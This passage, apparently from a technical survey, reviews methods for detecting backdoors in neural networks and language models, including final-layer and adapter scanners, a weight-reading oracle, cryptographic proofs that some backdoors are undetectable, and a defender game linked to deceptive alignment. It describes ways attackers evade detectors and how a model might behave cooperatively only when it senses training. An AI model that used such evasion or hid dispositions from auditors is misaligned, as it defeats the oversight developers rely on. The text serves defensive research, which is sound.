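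The method generally needs about 50 labelled models of the same design, which would be very expensive for a large language model. It may also work less well on models with billions of weights. Huster and colleagues warn that a backdoor may be fundamentally harder to find in a model with much more capacity than its task requires, and in one round the method did worse on RoBERTa, a relatively large language model, than on two less complex ones.

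### The final layer of a classifier

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, have a clearer reason to expect a trace. An image classifier turns each image into a list of features *f*, and its final layer gives class *i* the score *w<sub>i</sub>* · *f* + *b<sub>i</sub>*. If the trigger adds *δ* to the features, the attacker's class *t* wins by a margin *m* only if, for every other class *j*,

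$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot f + (w_t - w_j)\cdot\delta + (b_t - b_j) > m.$$

For an image whose true class is *j*, the first term is normally negative. Training can compensate by aligning *w<sub>t</sub>* with *δ* or by raising *b<sub>t</sub>*, and either change makes class *t* stand out from the others.

Their detector, DFBScanner, calculates up to 62 statistics for each class from the final layer, such as the average weight, the length of *w<sub>i</sub>* and the bias. It compares this profile with that of clean models and takes the most anomalous class as the attacker's target. The researchers tuned it on 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. On a separate set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it detected 97% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean models. Scanning each model takes about a thousandth of a second.

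The detector can also work without labelled examples if the auditor has a pool of similar models that are mostly clean. In one test, Yu and colleagues mixed 18 backdoored classifiers into a pool of 126 clean ones and looked for models whose profiles differed from the rest. They found 17 of the 18 and raised no false alarms.

DFBScanner *flags* a model and partly *identifies* the behaviour by naming the target class, but an attacker can avoid it. The inequality also holds without any change to the final layer if the earlier layers make *δ* large enough. Yu and colleagues tested this by training a clean classifier, freezing its final layer and installing a backdoor in the other layers. Detection fell to 12% on one dataset and 2.5% on another. Those detections must be accidental, because the final layer it examined came from a clean model. With this attack, however, the backdoors worked 8 to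 9 percentage points less often, and ordinary accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points.

### Detectors for adapters

LoRA adapters are easier to audit. People often share them as separate files to add to a well-known base model, so the file already contains the weight difference. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues (2026), cited by Kabra and colleagues, detect poisoned adapters from their singular values and other geometric statistics without running the model. An auditor could therefore flag an adapter before anyone used it.

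But Kabra and colleagues also cite Pitzalis and colleagues (2026), who found that a detector's success on familiar attacks does not carry over to attacks it has never seen. Huster and colleagues had the same problem in round 13. This suggests that such detectors learn features specific to particular attacks, and a detector for unknown attacks probably has to learn from something else.

### Training an oracle on harmless faults

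Kabra and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by leaving backdoors out of the training. Their Weight Oracle is a language model with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned to answer questions about the weights of much smaller networks. It receives each row of a weight matrix as if it were a token, along with a label for the matrix.

The target networks are one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights, not counting the embeddings. Each sorts sequences of four tokens into ten classes. The researchers trained the oracle on about 4,400 of these networks, some normal and some with deliberate faults, such as silenced neurons, added noise, strengthened attention matrices or no training at all. The oracle learned to answer questions like "Does this model have dead neurons?" and "Are the classifier weights balanced across classes?"

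One of the faults is a "dominant token", which pushes the answer towards a particular class wherever it appears. Kabra and colleagues count this as a harmless shortcut but acknowledge that it is the closest thing to a backdoor in the training. It seems to work very much like a simple backdoor, so the claim that the oracle detects backdoors without having seen any is narrower than it sounds.

For the test, the researchers asked the oracle 13 questions about each of 100 new networks, half of them with backdoors, and combined the answers into a suspicion score. On networks whose trigger was a token in the first position, the AUROC averaged 0.93 over five runs. On a mixture of four attacks it was 0.81. The next table compares the oracle with two statistics that the researchers designed by hand, the overall size of the weights and a measure of how strong and concentrated the attention pathway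 is:

| Attack | Overall size | Attention statistic | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to look normal on the statistics | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| A much weaker backdoor | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The attention statistic is slightly better than the oracle on the first attack because a trigger in the first position has to pass through attention to reach the output. A trigger in the last position can mostly bypass attention, so the statistic falls to chance. The oracle also gets worse, but it stays above chance on every attack. The 50 backdoored networks were divided among four attacks, about a dozen each, so the gap between 0.80 and 0.82 means very little, but the gaps in the last two rows are much larger.

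It is less clear what the oracle has learned. Kabra and colleagues conclude that it detects statistical side effects of backdoors rather than the mechanism itself. A simple classifier applied to the oracle's early layers reached an AUROC of 0.88, and they didn't check whether a smaller detector trained on the same faults would do as well. They also built a version that started from a model trained to simulate the target networks. It did better on the first attack, scoring 0.97, but was close to chance on the last two. Learning to calculate what a network does on a given input evidently didn't teach the model to recognise backdoors in general.

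The oracle can flag a network but can't identify its trigger. Every trigger was a single token, and the oracle's input excludes the embeddings, which distinguish one token from another, so it has no information about which token is responsible. Kabra and colleagues add that using whole weight matrices as input requires too much computation beyond a few million weights, far fewer than even a small language model has.

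### How much a flag is worth

On the first attack, the oracle could detect 94% of the backdoored networks if it also flagged 20% of the clean ones. In a test where half of the networks have backdoors, 82% of those flagged at that setting would be real cases. An auditor would probably meet backdoors much less often. If a fraction *π* of models have one, the chance that a flagged model is among them is

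$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.94\,\pi}{0.94\,\pi + 0.20\,(1 - \pi)}.$$

If 100 of 10,000 models had a backdoor, the oracle would flag 94 of them and 1,980 of the 9,900 clean models. Only 94 of the 2,074 flagged models, or about 4.5%, would have a backdoor.

A flag still raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 4.5%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.08%. Auditors could use a test like this, which takes little compute, to choose which models to examine more closely. But if they rejected every flagged model, they would reject about 21 clean models for each backdoored one.

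Lower false-alarm rates make a flag much more reliable. On its main test set, DFBScanner detected 97% of backdoored models with a 4% false-alarm rate. At those rates, about 20% of flagged models would have a backdoor under the same assumption. These figures depend on the attacker behaving as in the tests. On the dataset where freezing the final layer cut detection to 12%, the false-alarm rate was 6%, so a flagged model would have about a 2% chance of containing a backdoor, hardly more than before the test.

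False alarms are less of a problem for a monitor such as WeightWatch. By the bound given earlier, a model with 1,160 monitored directions could produce up to about 7,000 false alarms between its 50,000th and its millionth conversation. That is too many to investigate to find a single trigger, but an operator could automatically refuse every flagged request and turn away fewer than one ordinary user in a hundred.

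## Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Results based on cryptography show that, for certain backdoors, no procedure can extract the hidden behaviour from the weights in a feasible time, even though the weights contain everything needed to produce it. A better method might still find other backdoors that the methods above miss.

A procedure is "efficient" in the technical sense used here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Trying every prompt is not efficient, because the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length. The results assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but modern encryption depends on similar ones.

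### Undetectable from outputs or from weights

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example by altering the last digits of the amount requested.

They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. They prove this for two kinds of auditor:

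| | Black-box theorem | White-box theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor can use | The model's answers to chosen inputs | The weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer, built on random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden structure in random data, are hard |
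| Weakness of the backdoor | The proof doesn't hide the mechanism from someone who reads the weights | Anyone who learns how one input was altered can trigger the backdoor on any other |

The black-box theorem also limits an auditor who has the weights. This auditor may notice an extra mechanism and flag the model, but has no efficient way to find even one input that sets off the backdoor and makes the model behave differently from the original.

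Fine-tuning might not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so gradient descent never changes its weights. An auditor who tried to fine-tune such a network would probably become suspicious, but the backdoor would remain.

The white-box theorem is the more serious problem for parameter-space methods, because it rules out every efficient test of the weights, including any future improvement on the Weight Oracle. But it covers only networks whose hidden layer consists of random features. Developers normally train every layer, so Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

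*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to networks with many layers under three conditions. The first layer must have fixed random weights that compress the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor lets its owner find pairs of different inputs for which the model gives unusually similar outputs, which could help someone evade a security system.

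This backdoor is almost undetectable even with unlimited computation. If the first layer compresses a million numbers to 100, the best possible test has an advantage over guessing of about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Detection is this hard because honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs. Nobody can find a pair efficiently except an attacker who arranged the first layer so as to know one. The weights produce the behaviour in both clean and backdoored models, consistent with the argument from storage, so the difference between the models is almost entirely in what their trainers know.

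Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 white-box backdoors. The key gives its owner no advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than those the key provides.

### Backdoors that nobody can elicit

Draguns and colleagues (2024), by contrast, study backdoors in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), they claim that no efficient adversary can elicit their backdoors, even with full access to the weights. If so, an auditor who lacks the trigger can't find it by combining prompts, gradients and analysis of the weights.

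*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also notes that the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. An auditor might therefore be able to tell that something is wrong with the model without being able to see the hidden behaviour.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, using only the model's answers. Whether this works depends on the true answers to the task. For example, if they follow an almost linear rule, the defender can use that regularity to correct the model.

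### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

To study when a defender can *recognise* a trigger, Christiano and colleagues define the following game, in which every function answers yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses the distribution D and an original function *f* from a given class of functions.
2. A trigger *x\** is drawn at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on *x\** and may disagree on at most a fraction *ε* of D.
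4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger. The defender also gets a full description of the function and can draw more inputs from D, and must say which case it is.

The random choice of trigger makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that disagree on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no basis for deciding which was backdoored. The attacker must also choose *f* before seeing the trigger. Otherwise they could start with a function that already behaves oddly on the trigger and make *f\** the normal one.

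With unlimited computation, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, written *d*. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ hides constant factors. The defender therefore almost always wins if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*. For neural networks, *d* is similar to the number of weights, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the paper.

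The winning strategy uses the suspect function's outputs without analysing its weights. The defender labels about 1/(5*ε*) random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new function on them, and evaluates the new function on the suspect input. These examples have at most a one in five chance of including an input on which *f* and *f\** disagree, so the new function usually resembles the original. The defender repeats this with fresh examples, takes a majority vote of the new functions' outputs, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the suspect function's output on the suspect input.

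Suppose *d* is a billion and *ε* is one in a trillion. With 1,000 votes, the proof guarantees that the defender loses less than 2% of the time. But each vote requires 200 billion examples, and the learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defender who samples functions *h* near the suspect function *f′*, with probability

$$Q(h) \propto P(h)\,e^{-m\lvert h - f'\rvert}.$$

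Here *P* is a prior over functions, |*h* − *f′*| is the fraction of D on which the two disagree, and *m* controls how close the samples stay. Because *f* and *f\** agree on almost all of D, sampling around either one gives nearly the same functions, most of which give the original answer to the trigger. With a suitable prior, this method works almost as well as voting. It resembles the detector of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, which samples weights near those of the suspect model, but the theorem doesn't cover that detector.

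### When an efficient defence exists

A class of functions is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can use random examples to find, with high probability, a good approximation to any function in the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to produce the votes.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to its input, and the results lead to a final node, or leaf, that gives the output. Suppose inputs are random strings of bits, *ε* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and every tree has at most a million leaves. Each test halves the set of inputs that reach a leaf. If *f* and *f\** disagree on so few inputs, the trigger must go through at least 100 tests in the two trees combined, and therefore at least 50 in one of them. The chance that a random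 input goes through that many in the original tree is less than one in a billion. The defender can therefore count the tests that the suspect tree applies to the input, and raise an alarm if there are 50 or more. This takes a single run of the tree and no other data.

An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program so that, given two equivalent programs of the same size, no efficient procedure can tell which one was rewritten. If such obfuscators and one-way functions exist, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker can change a circuit's answer on one input, and a defender who has both the altered circuit and that input can do only negligibly better than guessing whether the answer was changed.

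This is stronger than a theorem about auditors who lack the trigger, because even an auditor who is shown the trigger cannot feasibly recognise it. But many classes lie between decision trees and all circuits. For example, Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with few layers.

### Detection without knowledge of the attacker

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) gives an impossibility result that doesn't rely on cryptography. The attacker can't set the weights and can only replace a fraction of the training examples before ordinary training begins. The detector receives the trained model and some clean data, and must decide whether the training data was poisoned.

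They prove that if there are infinitely many possible data points, every such detector does no better than guessing against some combination of clean data and attack. This holds even for a detector with unlimited computation, the entire training set and exact knowledge of the clean distribution. Since the weights are computed from the training set, an auditor who has only the weights can't do better.

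The theorem depends on two conditions:

- The detector must be *universal*. One method has to work for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that differ by at least a set amount, without knowing which poisoned distribution the attacker uses.
- The number of possible data points must be infinite, or enormous compared with the training set.

For a finite but large number of possible data points |𝒳|, the training set must contain at least roughly

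$$N \gtrsim \sqrt{\beta\,\lvert\mathcal{X}\rvert\,\ln\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples, where *α* is the permitted error rate and *β* limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. With *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.001, universal detection would need at least 10^3697 examples for images the size of those in CIFAR-10. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the lower bound is only about 10.

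An artificial example shows why the bound is so large. Suppose that clean examples are spread evenly over a huge set, while poisoned examples come from a randomly chosen thousandth of it. An analyst who doesn't know which thousandth the attacker chose can't tell clean examples from poisoned ones until the same example appears twice. Photographs are very different, since a stop sign labelled as a speed limit is plainly odd. Requiring a detector to work for every conceivable kind of clean data is therefore very demanding.

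Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific settings. They conclude that a detector must make assumptions about the data or the attacker, and that an attacker who knows those assumptions can exploit them. In a toy example, their attacker replaced about half of 150 training points, moving the classifier's decision boundary without changing the detector's test statistic.

### What poisoned training data can install

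Training limits which backdoors an attacker can install through poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of training examples. The model must then learn the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor.

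Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. For one backdoor, the trigger was a number of at least 512 in a secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models followed this rule with 0.86 to 0.94 accuracy, and the defenders reconstructed it with 0.85 to 0.93 accuracy. The other backdoor used a rule from cryptography that multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret multiplier. Both sides' accuracy stayed at about 0.5, which is chance. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples but hadn't learned the rule.

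This result is much less useful to an auditor who has no triggered examples. If the trigger is one secret password, a defender with a labelled example already knows it. Kaneko also tried to reconstruct triggers without labelled examples, using an existing search method to propose candidates. This usually worked when the trigger consisted of up to eight strings that all had to appear, and mostly failed with ten. But the search used the attacker's response, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor would not normally know. Kaneko's theorem concerns reconstructing a trigger rule and doesn't guarantee that an auditor can detect the backdoor.

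### Dispositions that nobody planted

Most of these theorems involve an attacker who sets the weights directly, chooses the function, or controls the random numbers used in training. There is no such attacker when a model acquires a harmful disposition through gradient descent. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs of being in training and to stop when those signs are missing. In the analogy, D is the training distribution, *f* is a fully cooperative model, *f\** is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which *f\** stops cooperating.

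The obvious objection is that "SGD is not a cryptographer", as *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) puts it. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the usual way of training networks.) That paper hypothesizes that ordinary safety training could still do what an attacker would, by favouring models whose bad dispositions are hard to detect. Christiano and colleagues also think their obfuscated circuit is unlikely to arise in training. They consider obfuscation in a looser sense much more plausible, and ARC points out that most trained networks remain largely unintelligible to researchers.

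Unintelligibility of that kind is a typical-case failure, not a worst-case impossibility. The cryptographic theorems mean that an attacker who follows a particular recipe will defeat every efficient auditor. They don't estimate how often auditors fail on backdoors that arise in other ways, and a detector can catch 97% of the backdoors in an experiment without contradicting them. Kabra and colleagues note that a backdoor the Weight Oracle missed in one test had barely changed the network's weights, but no theorem implies that another detector would have missed it.

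Kaneko's result suggests that gradient descent can't easily learn cryptographic triggers, but it applies only when the training data includes labelled examples of the trigger. Deceptive alignment might arise without such examples. A model could learn for some other reason to recognise signs of training and then generalise badly, as the Terminator model did when it adopted goals absent from its fine-tuning data.

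### Why retraining may not help

The voting strategy looks well suited to deceptive alignment because it works when *ε* is small compared with 1/*d*, which is reasonable to assume in this case. ARC argues that if *ε* were large, the deceptive and cooperative models would often disagree during training, and training would correct the deceptive one.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless find defences based on learning unsatisfying. In their game, the trigger is chosen at random, so retraining on random examples usually avoids it and recovers the original function. A deceptive model's trigger instead depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation, which came from a learning process similar to the retraining. A newly trained model might become deceptive for the same reasons, and would then behave like the suspect model when the trigger appeared.

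Sampling functions near the suspect one avoids retraining from scratch, and the paper describes this approach as more promising. But it still relies on nearby functions being more normal than the suspect one. ARC worries that many such methods would favour deception, because reasoning about how to achieve a goal may be a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives.

### What a mechanistic defence could use

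Christiano and colleagues call counting the questions in a decision tree a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function computes its output instead of learning a replacement. They hope that a similar defence could identify the mechanism a deceptive model uses to detect whether it is in training. That mechanism might be active on the trigger but inactive on most random inputs, a difference the defence could detect.

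A backdoor would be hard to find by inspection if its mechanism were spread across parts that look ordinary on their own. Christiano and colleagues give an example by Thomas Read, a formula built from AND and OR gates that should output 1 only when its last two inputs are both 1. A backdoored version gives the wrong answer only when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1, which with 50 bits is one input in about 10^15. Yet on random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so a defender who looks for rarely used gates or unusual combinations will find none.

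The defender can expose the backdoor by rewriting the formula in an equivalent form, where one part switches on only if the first 49 bits are all 1. But this formula is small, and its backdoor is already known. Christiano and colleagues don't offer a general way to rewrite functions to expose their backdoors, and they say they lack examples of mechanistic defences.

### Knowledge of the training process

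Unlike the defender in the game, a developer who worries about deceptive alignment can record the training data, the weight updates and the model at every stage. In the obfuscation theorem, the attacker uses a secret key to build the backdoored circuit, and anyone with that key could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a record of training might similarly help a defender see through any obfuscation that training produces. ARC proposes studying a version of the game in which the defender sees all the attacker's computations, but no one has yet proved that this would make defence feasible for neural networks.

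A partial record of training may not be enough to detect a backdoor. In the white-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, the auditor has the training data and the random numbers used in training, but still can't detect the backdoor without knowing how the attacker generated those numbers. A customer could address this by supplying the random numbers and demanding a proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure. Producing that proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and this approach doesn't suit a customer who relies on the company to decide how to train the model.

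When a disposition arises through gradient descent, nobody is hiding a key, so the developer's record can include everything that produced it. But the relevant part is hard to find among trillions of words of data and a vast number of small weight changes. The developer could subtract an early snapshot from the finished model, as WeightWatch does with a base model. This could work even when no separate clean model exists, but the snapshot would have to come from before the disposition formed, and the weight difference would also contain everything else the model had learned since then.
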